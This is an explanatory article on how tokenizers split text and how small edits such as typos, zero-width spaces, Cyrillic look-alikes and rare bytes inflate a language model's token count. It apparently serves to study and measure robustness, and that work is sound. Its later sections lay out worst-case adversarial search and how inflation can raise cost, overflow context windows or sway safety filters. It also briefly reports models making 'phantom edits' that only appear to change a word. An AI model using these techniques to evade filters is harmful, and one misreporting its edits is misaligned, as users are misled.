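# Token inflation: how small edits to text lengthen a language model's input, and why this matters for safety

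## How a tokenizer turns text into tokens

Token inflation is an increase in the number of tokens in a text after a small edit. Tokens are the units in which a language model processes and generates text. Each is a string from the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token. Before the model processes any text, a much simpler program called the tokenizer converts it into a sequence of tokens. The tokenizer follows mechanical rules, and the effect of an edit depends on those rules.

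### Why models read tokens and not letters

The neural network inside a language model works on numbers. The model's designers must choose in advance a finite vocabulary of strings, called tokens, and give each one a numeric ID. Each ID points to a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which the network takes as its input.

A tokenizer's list of tokens would be shortest if it held only single letters. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) explains that this would make sequences long and give each token little meaning, since "c" carries less than "car". Whole words give short sequences, but the list would have to be enormous, and a word missing from it would have no ID. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) put the typical vocabulary of a machine translation system at 30,000 to 50,000 words, too few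 for a language like German, which keeps forming new compounds. The paper's method kept common words whole and broke rare ones into fragments, and nearly all language models now do something similar.

Vocabularies have grown since then. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. Among recent open models, MiniCPM5-2B has 130,560, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has 200,061 and Qwen3.8 has 248,077, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

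### Byte-pair encoding

The most common method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It began in 1994 as a data compression technique, and Sennrich and colleagues later adapted it to words. According to Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, the models that use BPE include OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3, Google's Gemma and the first two generations of Claude.

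BPE's learning phase happens once. A program splits a large body of text into single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, records the join as a merge rule, and counts again, repeating until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. This produces a vocabulary and a list of merge rules, with earlier rules ranked higher.

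*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) defines encoding exactly. The tokenizer splits a new text into characters. It then finds the highest-ranked merge rule that applies anywhere in the text, applies it once at the leftmost possible place, and searches again from the top of the list. It stops when no rule applies.

Take a toy list of four rules, in order of rank:

1. l + o → lo
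2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er
4. low + er → lower

The vocabulary consists of the single letters plus the four strings on the right. The word "lower" passes through these stages:

| Rule applied | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r | 5 |
| 1 | lo, w, e, r | 4 |
| 2 | low, e, r | 3 |
| 3 | low, er | 2 |
| 4 | lower | 1 |

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate the method with a very similar list that lacks the fourth rule, so their "lower" stays at two tokens. The toy list shortens other words less. "Lowest" becomes "low", "e", "s", "t", and "newer" becomes "n", "e", "w", "er".

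Rule 4 joins the token "low" to the token "er". It can apply only after rules 1, 2 and 3 have applied, so a single wrong letter can prevent more than one merge. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) describes real merge lists as having the same hierarchy, so if the learning phase built "ant" from "an" and "t", the token "ant" can form only after "a" and "n" have merged.

The ranking sometimes gives results that a reader would not expect. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", yet Vieira and colleagues show that its tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", because the "h" merges with what follows it before the rule T + h can apply. BPE applies its merge rules in ranked order, even when this doesn't produce the longest or most sensible tokens.

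### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, the method used in Google's BERT model, encodes text without a merge list. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which finds the longest string in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off as a token, and repeats with what remains. "Johanson" may become "johan" and "son", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. An example from Sawada and Goyal, who split "quantize" in several ways with the same vocabulary, shows the difference from BPE. Merge rules give "qu", "an", "tize". Taking the longest piece first also gives three tokens, "quanti", "z", "e", although "quant" and "ize" would have been enough. If no piece fits at some point in the word, WordPiece replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token, and the model gets no information about its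 spelling.

Unigram, introduced in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), gives every token a probability and chooses the most probable split of the text. The probability of a split into tokens x₁, …, x_M is the product p(x₁) × … × p(x_M). Suppose, with invented numbers, that "low" has probability 0.01, "er" 0.02 and "lower" 0.0001. Then "low" + "er" scores 0.0002, twice as much as the single token, so Unigram outputs two tokens even though "lower" is in the vocabulary. Unigram also builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with far too many candidate strings, estimates their probabilities, discards those whose removal least worsens the fit to the training text, and repeats, always keeping single characters. Because every split has a probability, Unigram can also produce splits other than the most probable one. Kudo used this to train translation models on varying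 splits of the same sentence, and shows five splits of "Hello World".

### Pre-tokenizers and bytes

Before BPE merges anything, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text at spaces, punctuation and similar marks. The merge rules then run inside each piece separately, so no token crosses a cut. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that a word between spaces therefore always gets the same token or tokens, whatever its neighbours are. Designers make different choices about where to cut. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3.8 gives every digit of a number its own token, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash allows groups of up to three digits.

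Splitting text at spaces works well for English. It does much less for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, or for "minified" program code, which a tool has stripped of every unnecessary space. Berglund and van der Merwe raise both cases. A long stretch of such text can reach the merge rules as one piece.

Then there is the matter of characters outside the basic Latin alphabet. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The dominant scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, a digit or a common punctuation mark, and two, three or four bytes for any other character. A vocabulary with a place for every character would spend thousands of places on rare ones. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, sort well-known models by how they avoid this:

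- Byte-level vocabularies start from the 256 possible bytes where the toy example started from letters, and BPE merges bytes. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 work this way.
- Other vocabularies consist of whole characters and strings of characters, with a set of byte tokens in reserve. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3 belong here.

With a reserve of this kind, a character that has no token of its own becomes one token per byte, which is called byte fallback. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, Gemma 3's tokenizer turns the "multiocular o", a letter found in a single fifteenth-century manuscript, into three tokens. A byte-level vocabulary splits rare characters in much the same way, except that a merge rule may join some of the bytes into one token. For example, the Devanagari letter अ has three bytes, but one of OpenAI's vocabularies encodes it as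 two tokens.

Tokenizers hardly ever break characters into single bytes in ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through three byte-level tokenizers. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, single bytes from broken-up characters made up 0.045% of all tokens in English web text, 0.44% in Chinese, 1.3% in Korean and 45% in Amharic. The share depends more on the tokenizer's vocabulary than on the language. For Hebrew, it was 0.22% with Qwen3.8, 12% with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 44% with MiniCPM5-2B.

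### One string, many tokenizations

The toy vocabulary can spell "lower" in seven ways. One is the single token "lower". The other six combine "low", "lo" + "w" or "l" + "o" + "w" with either "er" or "e" + "r". The tokenizer always outputs the single token, which is the canonical tokenization of the string. Vieira and colleagues give a test for canonical tokenizations that joins the tokens into text, runs the tokenizer on that text, and checks whether the same tokens come out.

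The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 for a short "Hello, world" string in GPT-2's vocabulary. BPE produces only one of these splits, called the canonical tokenization, because the ranking determines which pair merges next and position breaks any tie. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that SentencePiece and HuggingFace, two popular libraries that apply the rules in slightly different orders, produce the same tokenization for any merge list that comes from an ordinary learning phase.

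A model is normally trained only on the canonical tokenization of each text, because its training text went through the same tokenizer. Kudo's training on varied splits is a deliberate exception. The model still gives each of the other tokenizations some small probability, and it can produce one when it generates text.

### How many characters a token holds

A model does more computation on a text with more tokens, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The limit on how much text a model can take in at once, called the context window, is also measured in tokens.

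A common rule of thumb is that one token equals four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Roberts and colleagues tested this rule on ten tokenizers and eight kinds of text, with fifty samples of at least 1,000 characters of each. For most tokenizers, essays and Python code had the most characters per token, nearly ten times as many as emoji, which had the fewest. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. Characters per token also differed between tokenizers on the same kind of text, by roughly 20 to 50% in most cases and by 100% for emoji and the digits of π. The Fuyu model's tokenizer splits the 28-letter word "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four tokens, while the tokenizer of the first Llama models splits it into nine.

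Zhang and colleagues are the better source for absolute figures. They count bytes per token, but in English and code a byte is nearly always one character.

| Kind of text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| English Wikipedia | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.65 |
| Code from GitHub | 3.47 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Mathematics | 3.28 | 3.63 | 3.57 |

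Digits and punctuation explain much of the drop in the last two rows, since most of them take a token each. The row for code is hard to reconcile with the result of Roberts and colleagues, who found Python near the top. Their code came from one library in one language, while Zhang's came from a broad sample of GitHub, and this difference may fully explain the discrepancy.

So four characters per token is a little low for English prose with these tokenizers. The figure can also change from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic said the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of text.

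The word version of the rule depends heavily on which words the text contains. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares eleven tokenizers on the same texts and finds 1.22 to 1.26 tokens per English word, or about 0.8 words per token. For English words drawn at random from a large dictionary, Roberts and colleagues find only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, so a rare word usually takes two or three tokens.

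Tokenizers differ more on other languages than on English. In the same eleven-tokenizer comparison, Yoruba takes between 1.7 and 3.1 tokens per word. A Thai character has three bytes in UTF-8, so the byte counts from Zhang and colleagues imply roughly three and a half Thai characters per token with Qwen3.8 and about one with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. All three of their tokenizers produce more tokens than characters in Amharic. Khmer characters also have three bytes, and MiniCPM5-2B averages only 1.05 bytes per Khmer token, so nearly every character takes three tokens.

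## What token inflation is and how it is measured

Token inflation concerns a text and a slightly edited copy of it, under one and the same tokenizer. Write T(x) for the canonical tokenization of a text x, and n(x) for the number of tokens in it. If an edit turns x into x′, the token inflation ratio is

R(x, x′) = n(x′) / n(x)

A ratio of 1 means the token count has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Under the four toy merge rules, "lower" is a single token. If someone changes the second letter to make "lxwer", only the rule e + r still applies. The tokenizer then outputs four tokens, "l", "x", "w" and "er", so the ratio for this one-word text is 4.

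The ratio has an upper limit. Each token represents at least one byte, so a text can't have more tokens than bytes. Replacing one plain letter with another adds no bytes, so for ordinary English the limit is a little above four, the usual number of bytes per token, however many letters change. Inserting characters adds bytes, which raises the limit.

The count doesn't show whether the tokens are still the same ones. For that, researchers use token edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn T(x) into T(x′):

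d(x, x′) = S + I + D

Here S, I and D are the numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions in a shortest conversion. An insertion adds one token and a deletion removes one, so n(x′) − n(x) = I − D. If every edit is a substitution, the token count does not change. *PairAlign* (2026), a paper on audio tokens, reports the three numbers separately because a tokenizer could otherwise reach a low distance just by producing shorter sequences. The normalised distance, d/n(x), sets an upper limit on inflation, since R cannot exceed 1 + d/n(x).

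Boundary shift is about where tokens begin and end. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, defines it for one letter a placed in front of a text x. Number the characters of x from 0 and note, for each one, where its token starts and ends. Then tokenize the longer text ax, subtract one from every position so that the old characters line up again, and compare:

ρ(a, x) = 1 + the last position whose token has a different start or end

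If no token differs, ρ is 0. Nidhögg calls ρ the origin ripple and proves for which merge lists it has a limit. Work on DNA models uses its own stability score.

### Where the measures disagree

Nidhögg uses the example of a tokenizer whose only merge rule is a + a → aa. This tokenizer splits "aaaaaa" into three tokens, "aa", "aa", "aa". Adding an "a" at the front makes the merging start one letter earlier, which gives "aa", "aa", "aa", "a". Each original letter is now in a token with a different start, so the ripple is 6, the full length of the original text. But the new token sequence is the old one with a single "a" added at the end, so the token edit distance is 1. For a run of 1,000 letters, the ripple is 1,000, the token edit distance is still 1, and the inflation ratio is 501/500, or 1.002.

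Real words give other combinations. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, shows how three of them split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro". The "boston" row comes from *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022).

| Edit | Tokens before | Tokens after | R | d | Boundaries inside the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" before "aaaaaa" | aa, aa, aa | aa, aa, aa, a | 1.33 | 1 | all move |
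| "doctor" to "doctro", Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro | 1 | 2 | the only one moves |
| "doctor" to "doctro", mBERT | doctor | doc, tro | 2 | 2 | one appears |
| "doctor" to "doctro", Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 3 | 3 | two appear |
| "bosfon" to "boston" | bo, sf, on | boston | 0.33 | 3 | two disappear |

With the Comma tokenizer, the typo replaces every token in the word and adds none. A substitution can even keep the token boundaries the same. Qwen3.8 gives each digit its own token, so changing a 7 to a 9 replaces just one token. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a corrupted number is still a valid number and is too short to split. R is 1 for such an edit, even though it changes the answer to the sum in the prompt.

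The last row is a correction. Misspelled words usually take more tokens than correct ones, so fixing the spelling usually lowers the count. Reversing an edit leaves the token edit distance unchanged but turns the inflation ratio into its reciprocal, here from 3 to 1/3. Adding text doesn't always add tokens. *TokTier* (2026) gives the example of a request that ends in "pipe" and continues with "line". Llama 3.1 has a single token for "pipeline", which replaces the old last token, so the count stays the same.

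### Random edits and chosen edits

There are two quite different numbers to report for the same text. One is the average of R over random edits. The other is the worst case within an edit budget of k:

W(x, k) = the largest R(x, x′) over every x′ within k edits of x

The average and worst-case token counts already differ for "lower". Replacing the first or second letter with any other letter gives four tokens, and replacing any of the remaining three gives three, so the average over positions is 3.4 and the worst case is 4. If insertions count as edits, a single insertion can give five tokens, as in "lxower".

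Average inflation can be very small in longer texts. Zhu and colleagues put a typing error into one word in ten of 500 school maths problems. With neighbouring-key errors, the average prompt grew from 59 tokens to 62, a ratio of 1.05. Yet one prompt elsewhere in the study grew from 48 tokens to 63, a ratio of 1.31, without anyone searching for a bad case. The tokenizers of open models are public files, so an adversary can run one on thousands of drafts and send the draft with the most tokens. An average over random typing errors is therefore a poor guide to how much inflation an adversary can achieve.

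*Robust Encodings* (2020) allows an adversary at most one edit per word. The adversary may insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two adjacent letters, but the first and last letters must stay the same. This leaves 431,842,320 variants of the sentence "the movie was miserable" to search. The paper studied classifiers, whose output can depend on the combination of misspellings, so a certain answer about a classifier requires some way of covering all the variants.

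Token counts are far easier to maximize. The 431,842,320 possible sentences come from multiplying 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", including the unedited words. If a pre-tokenizer splits text at spaces, the adversary can choose the version with the most tokens for each word separately. That takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 attempts, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Researchers therefore have little excuse for reporting only the average for models that split text at spaces.

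The edits that add the most tokens may not be the ones that most harm the model's answers. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random token substitutions with ones chosen by an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to make its predictions as bad as possible. For each chosen substitution, the paper also tests a random token at the same position. This control separates the effect of the position from the effect of the replacement token, and experiments on token inflation could use the same design.

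### What does not count as token inflation

The inflation ratio splits into a factor for length and a factor for characters per token:

R = (length of x′ / length of x) × (characters per token in x / characters per token in x′)

Padding a prompt with extra sentences raises its character count but leaves the number of characters per token about the same. A misspelling lowers the number of characters per token and barely changes the character count. Invisible characters add to the character count even though readers can't see them, and they can also lower the number of characters per token.

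Zhu and colleagues compared typos with padding in maths prompts. Filler such as "um" and "you know" brought the prompts to 63 tokens, while neutral padding and keyboard errors each brought them to 62. These counts are too close to distinguish the edits, but the typos had a lower overlap with the original tokens (0.92, compared with 0.99 for filler and padding). In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tests character-level attacks, one model lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible space followed every character, and 16% when 300 words of neutral boilerplate followed the text.

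Encoding an unchanged string differently isn't token inflation either. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 10,000 model responses into the smallest pieces the tokenizer allows, and got 4.55 times as many tokens on average without changing any characters. This requires direct access to the token sequence, which the adversary has in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026). Someone who can only send text can't do it, because the tokenizer always outputs the canonical tokenization.

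Models can produce such encodings themselves. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that should replace a word but instead output different tokens that spell the same text, which the paper calls "phantom edits". Re-encoding also helps separate the effects of a typo from those of the extra token it adds. The tokenizer in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives "young" one token and "youneg" two, so the researchers also built inputs without typos that have as many tokens as the misspelled ones.

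Other attacks make a model write longer answers, so the extra tokens are in the output and the prompt may be short. The terminology is confusing because *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) uses "token inflation" for a provider secretly lengthening the answers it bills for. Wang and colleagues define a "token inflation ratio" for models trained to write more tokens than their text needs. They divide the number of tokens the model generated by the number in the canonical encoding of the same text, so the ratio compares two encodings of one string and involves no edit.

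Finally, an attacker with access to a model's files could tamper with the tokenizer. If they delete the rule l + o from the toy list, "lower" goes from one token to four ("l", "o", "w", "er") for everyone who sends that word, though the text is unchanged. In token inflation, the tokenizer T stays fixed and only the text x changes, so the attacker needs access only to the text.

### Token edit distance under random noise

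*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, August 2026) measures how much random noise changes token sequences and model outputs. It mainly compares character noise, which replaces each character with a random one at a fixed probability, with word dropout, which deletes each word at a fixed probability. The table gives the normalised token edit distance at a probability of 10%.

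| Tokenizer | Characters replaced | Words dropped |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Character noise thus disturbs the tokens 6 to 10 times as much as word dropout. Part of the gap arises because the study applies the 10% noise rate to each character in one case and to each word in the other. A five-letter word has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact under character noise, so the noise changes about four in ten such words, while word dropout deletes one in ten. The gap is smaller per edit. Tao and colleagues report that changing one character moves 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and deleting one word moves 1.0 to 1.7.

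These distances are not inflation ratios. Word dropout, for example, produces a positive distance while shortening the sequence. For character noise, the limit R ≤ 1 + d/n(x) means average inflation was at most 1.66 with Qwen2.5's tokenizer and 1.86 with GTR-T5's. The true averages could be well below these limits, because many of the token edits may be substitutions.

Tao and colleagues tested how noise changes the outputs of 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences. They compared each model's next-token probabilities on the clean and noisy versions of a sentence using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. At 10% character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models' response curves differed more from one another under character noise, where the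 spread was 4.8% of the mean, than under word noise, where it was 2.0%.

The paper's explanation is that each tokenizer splits a damaged word differently. Its best support comes from nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. Under character noise, the spread was 14.2% across all nine models, but 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose members share a tokenizer. The researchers also trained a model that reads single characters and three ordinary models with the same recipe. At 10% character noise, the character model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while the others kept 49 to 55%.

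The tokenizer can't fully explain the divergence, though. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, yet their divergence rises from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion. Tao and colleagues also report that, at equal token edit distance, a word edit moves a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. It matters which tokens change, because deleting a word also removes its meaning.

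### Why published figures are hard to compare

Tao and colleagues use "10% noise" to mean one character in ten, while Zhu and colleagues use it to mean one word in ten. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) instead draws typos per token. The nominal level can also differ a lot from how much of the text changes. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), punctuation noise at 100% altered 26% of the words, while typos at the same setting altered 76%.

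The size of an edit also depends on whether it is measured in bytes or characters. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026), on hidden marks in model-written text, counts the bytes an edit removes and the bytes it inserts. Adding a zero-width space, which is invisible, inserts three bytes, and swapping a Latin "a" for its Cyrillic look-alike replaces one byte with two. Each is a single edit when measured in characters. A limit of ten characters therefore lets an adversary change the text much more than a limit of ten bytes.

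Text length has the largest effect on the ratio. If k edits add g tokens each on average, then

R = 1 + k × g / n(x)

The edit that turns "lower" into "lxwer" adds three tokens. The ratio of the edited token count to the original is 4 if the word is alone and 1.03 if it is in a text of 100 tokens. Equally damaging edits can therefore produce a high ratio in a one-line prompt and a low ratio in a long document. A ratio is informative only if the reader also knows the length of the original text, the number and kind of edits, and whether the edits were chosen at random or by searching for the longest result.

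### The safety argument

Token inflation is a concern because a small edit can make a model's input much longer in tokens while leaving the text nearly the same to a person or to a filter that compares characters. This argument has three claims, and each needs a different test.

1. Inflation raises cost. A few edits make whoever runs the model, or pays for its tokens, spend noticeably more. The relevant figure is the worst-case ratio, and the relevant comparison is with padding, which adds tokens without any trick. Inflation gives an attacker an advantage only where something limits the visible changes or the length in characters.
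2. Inflation pushes text out of the context window. A document that used to fit exceeds the limit after the edits, and the system cuts off instructions or evidence that the model needed. If the document nearly fills the window, a ratio barely above 1 is enough.
3. Inflation changes what models do. A model answers differently, or a safety filter reaches a different verdict, because familiar words arrive in unfamiliar pieces. The token count may be the wrong measure here, since an edit can replace tokens without adding any. A good test has to separate the extra tokens from the unfamiliar ones, and both from the loss of information in the misspelling itself.

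## Why one changed character can split a token

Each merge in BPE turns two tokens into one. If a text x starts as b(x) symbols and the tokenizer carries out m(x) merges, the final count is

n(x) = b(x) − m(x)

An edit can therefore add tokens in two ways, by adding symbols and by preventing merges:

n(x′) − n(x) = symbols added + merges lost

The symbols are bytes in a byte-level tokenizer and letters in the toy example. Replacing one plain letter with another adds no symbols, so any extra tokens come from lost merges.

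### Blocked merges

All four toy merge rules apply to the five letters of "lower", leaving one token. In the misspelling "lowar", rules 1 and 2 still build "low", but rule 3 can't apply because there is no "e" before the "r". Without "er", rule 4 can't apply either. Losing these two merges leaves three tokens: "low", "a" and "r".

The misspelling "lqwer" adds more tokens. Like "lxwer", it takes four, because rule 1 can no longer produce the "lo" that rules 2 and 4 depend on.

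The difference comes from how many merges each letter takes part in. The "l" and the "o" take part in three, which build "lo", "low" and "lower", while the other letters take part in two each. An edit adds the most tokens when it blocks an early merge that later merges depend on.

The kind of edit matters too:

| Edit to "lower" | Fewest tokens | Most tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 2 (low, r) | 3 (l, w, er) |
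| Replace a letter | 3 (low, a, r) | 4 (l, q, w, er) |
| Swap two neighbours | 3 (low, r, e) | 4 (o, l, w, er) |
| Double a letter | 2 (lower, r) | 4 (lo, o, w, er) |
| Insert a new letter | 2 (lower, q) | 5 (l, q, o, w, er) |

Inserting a letter can add the most tokens because it adds a symbol as well as blocking merges. Deleting a letter removes a symbol, which offsets one of the lost merges. A letter added at the very end of the word blocks no merges and adds one token.

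In principle, changing one letter could split a long word into single letters. Suppose a merge list builds a ten-letter word from the left, one letter at a time. The first letter takes part in all nine merges, so changing it would leave ten tokens. If the merge list joins equal halves instead, each letter of a sixteen-letter word takes part in only four merges, and changing one letter gives five tokens. Real vocabularies rarely split a word into single letters, because they contain merges for most common letter pairs, so the leftover letters join in new ways.

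### Misspellings of real words

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, call such changes "token-breaking" edits and give "reactivate", "card" and "would" as examples. The "boston" row below comes from *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, and the "assembly" row comes from *LiteToken* (2026). The last row, for "dictionary" without a space in front, comes from Kaushal and Mahowald's *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022).

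| Word | Misspelling | Tokens before | Tokens after | Letters in misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | bosfon | 1 | 3 (bo, sf, on) | 6 |
| reactivate | reactviate | 1 | 3 (react, via, te) | 10 |
| card | crd | 1 | 2 (c, rd) | 3 |
| would | woudd | 1 | 3 (wo, ud, d) | 5 |
| assembly | asssembly | 1 | 2 (ass, sembly) | 9 |
| dictionary | dicionary | 2 (d, ictionary) | 3 (d, icion, ary) | 9 |

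None of these words splits entirely into single letters. "Reactviate" has ten letters but takes only three tokens, because "react" comes before the swapped letters and "via" and "te" happen to be tokens too. "Crd" is one letter shorter than "card" but takes one more token.

A vocabulary can contain a token like "sembly", which merge rules produced as a step toward "assembly" and which hardly ever occurs otherwise. A typo can leave such an intermediate token on its own, and *LiteToken* notes that it may confuse some models.

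The "boston" example comes from a WordPiece tokenizer, which looks for the longest match instead of applying merges. The longest match at the start of "boston" is the whole word, but at the start of "bosfon" it is only "bo", and the search starts again at "sf". The effect is much the same as with BPE.

Some misspellings don't add tokens. *TokSuite* notes that a tokenizer trained on web text full of the typo "teh" is likely to have a token for it. An edit can also turn one common word into another, such as "card" into "cart".

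An adversary can choose from many variants of a word. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a word of eight or more letters has, on average, over 200 tokenizations across all its forms and misspellings in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of training text.

### Spaces, digits and punctuation

If a pre-tokenizer splits text at spaces, inserting a space into a one-token word always produces at least two tokens. In "low er", the space falls where the last merge joined the word, so the word loses only that merge, whereas in "l ower" it loses three merges. Readers will notice the added space in both cases.

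Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Kaushal and Mahowald's examples, "dictionary" is one token with a space in front and two without. A correctly spelled word can therefore split because of the character before it. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer cuts wherever letters meet punctuation, so an ordinary-looking edit like adding an opening bracket in front of "dictionary" should turn one token into three, including the bracket.

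GPT-2's pre-tokenizer also cuts where letters meet digits, so "Ca1rd", an edit that Cohen and colleagues use, must take at least three tokens. Newer tokenizers don't always separate punctuation from the letters next to it. *LiteToken* gives the example of ".assembly", which can split into ".as" and "sembly".

Moving a space can split the words on both sides of it. *TokSuite* has a Turkish example in which "gün sayısı" ("day count") becomes "güns ayısı". The mBERT and Llama 3.2 tokenizers each produce four tokens from the two damaged words.

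Extra spaces between words are harder to notice, and at the end of a line they are invisible. According to *TokSuite*, GPT-2's tokenizer gives every space in a run its own token. Most of the other tokenizers have tokens for whole runs of spaces, and mBERT's and XGLM's reduce any run to one space.

### Capitals and look-alike letters

A capital letter is a different byte from its lowercase form, so it blocks merges as any other substituted letter would. Under the toy rules, "Lower" and "lOwer" take four tokens each and "LOWER" takes five. Changing the case doesn't change the number of bytes, and readers see the change but rarely mind it.

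In real vocabularies, many common words have one token in lowercase and another with a capital first letter, so capitalizing a word need not split it. Cohen and colleagues say that a change of case typically leaves a word as a single token. This always holds for models that convert text to lowercase first. For other models, it is plausible for "Card" but doubtful for "caRd", one of the edits they list, because that string is too rare in ordinary text to become a token in most vocabularies.

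Several Cyrillic letters, including those for a, e and o, look the same as Latin ones in most fonts. Replacing a Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike blocks the same merges as a typo and adds a byte, but the extra byte doesn't always add a token. In a Serbian example from Firestone and colleagues, Qwen3's vocabulary encodes the two bytes of a lone "Г" as one token. Spelled with a Cyrillic "o", "lower" takes four tokens if the vocabulary has a token for that letter and five if it doesn't.

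Accented letters can also be encoded differently without looking different. Unicode can store "é" as one character of two bytes, or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, which takes three bytes in all. Ten of the fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite* keep this difference, while the other four first convert text to a standard form. XGLM's conversion changes the most, since it also turns decorative letters into plain ones, though the Unicode standard it uses leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

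*Antares-Smaug* claims that readers can't see any of its character-level edits. That is fair for Cyrillic look-alikes but not for the full-width letters on its list of edits, which are visibly wider than normal ones.

### Invisible and rare characters

A zero-width space inserted into a one-token word normally turns it into at least three tokens: the part before the space, the space itself and the part after it. Eleven of the fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite* keep zero-width characters as tokens. ByT5, which reads raw bytes, uses three tokens for each one. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM remove zero-width characters or convert them to ordinary ones, so inserting them may not add any tokens.

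An adversary can insert as many invisible characters as the edit budget allows. For example, inserting a hundred zero-width spaces between two letters doesn't change how the text looks, but it adds about a hundred tokens if each space takes one token.

Byte fallback can turn one rare character into several tokens. The bold "𝐨" that Unicode provides for mathematics looks like one letter in an odd style, but it has four bytes. If a vocabulary has no token for it and no merges for its bytes, "l𝐨wer" becomes seven tokens: "l", four single bytes, "w" and "er".

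In tokenizers without byte fallback, a rare character can lower the token count instead of raising it. mBERT's tokenizer replaces what it can't encode with an "unknown" token, and TokenMonster's ignores unknown characters.

The next table shows the maximum number of tokens that one edit of each kind can produce from "lower". Where it gives two numbers, the smaller applies if the vocabulary has a token for the new character or, for the space, a merge that joins it to the next letter. The larger applies if all the new bytes stay separate.

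| Edit | Bytes added | Most tokens | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 0 | 4 | a typo |
| One capital | 0 | 4 | an odd capital |
| Inserted space | 1 | 4 or 5 | a gap |
| Cyrillic look-alike | 1 | 4 or 5 | nothing |
| Zero-width space | 3 | 5 or 7 | nothing |
| Bold mathematical letter | 3 | 4 or 7 | an odd letter |

### The ceiling

Since a text can't have more tokens than bytes, n(x′) ≤ b(x′) for a byte-level tokenizer. Dividing by the original token count gives a ceiling on the inflation ratio:

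R ≤ b(x′) / n(x) = (b(x′) / b(x)) × (b(x) / n(x))

The first factor is the edited text's length in bytes divided by the original's, and the second is the number of bytes per token in the original. Typos that only replace or swap plain letters leave the byte count unchanged, so the first factor is 1 and the ceiling is 4.43 for English web text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer and exactly 1 for ByT5.

Characters of several bytes raise the ceiling. Replacing k plain letters with characters of c bytes gives

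R ≤ (b(x) + k(c − 1)) / n(x)

and inserting k such characters gives

R ≤ (b(x) + kc) / n(x)

For 1,000 bytes of English, or about 226 tokens, the ceiling on token inflation is 4.43. A hundred zero-width spaces add 300 bytes and raise the ceiling to about 5.8. Replacing every character with a four-byte character would raise it to 17.7, though the result would no longer look like normal text.

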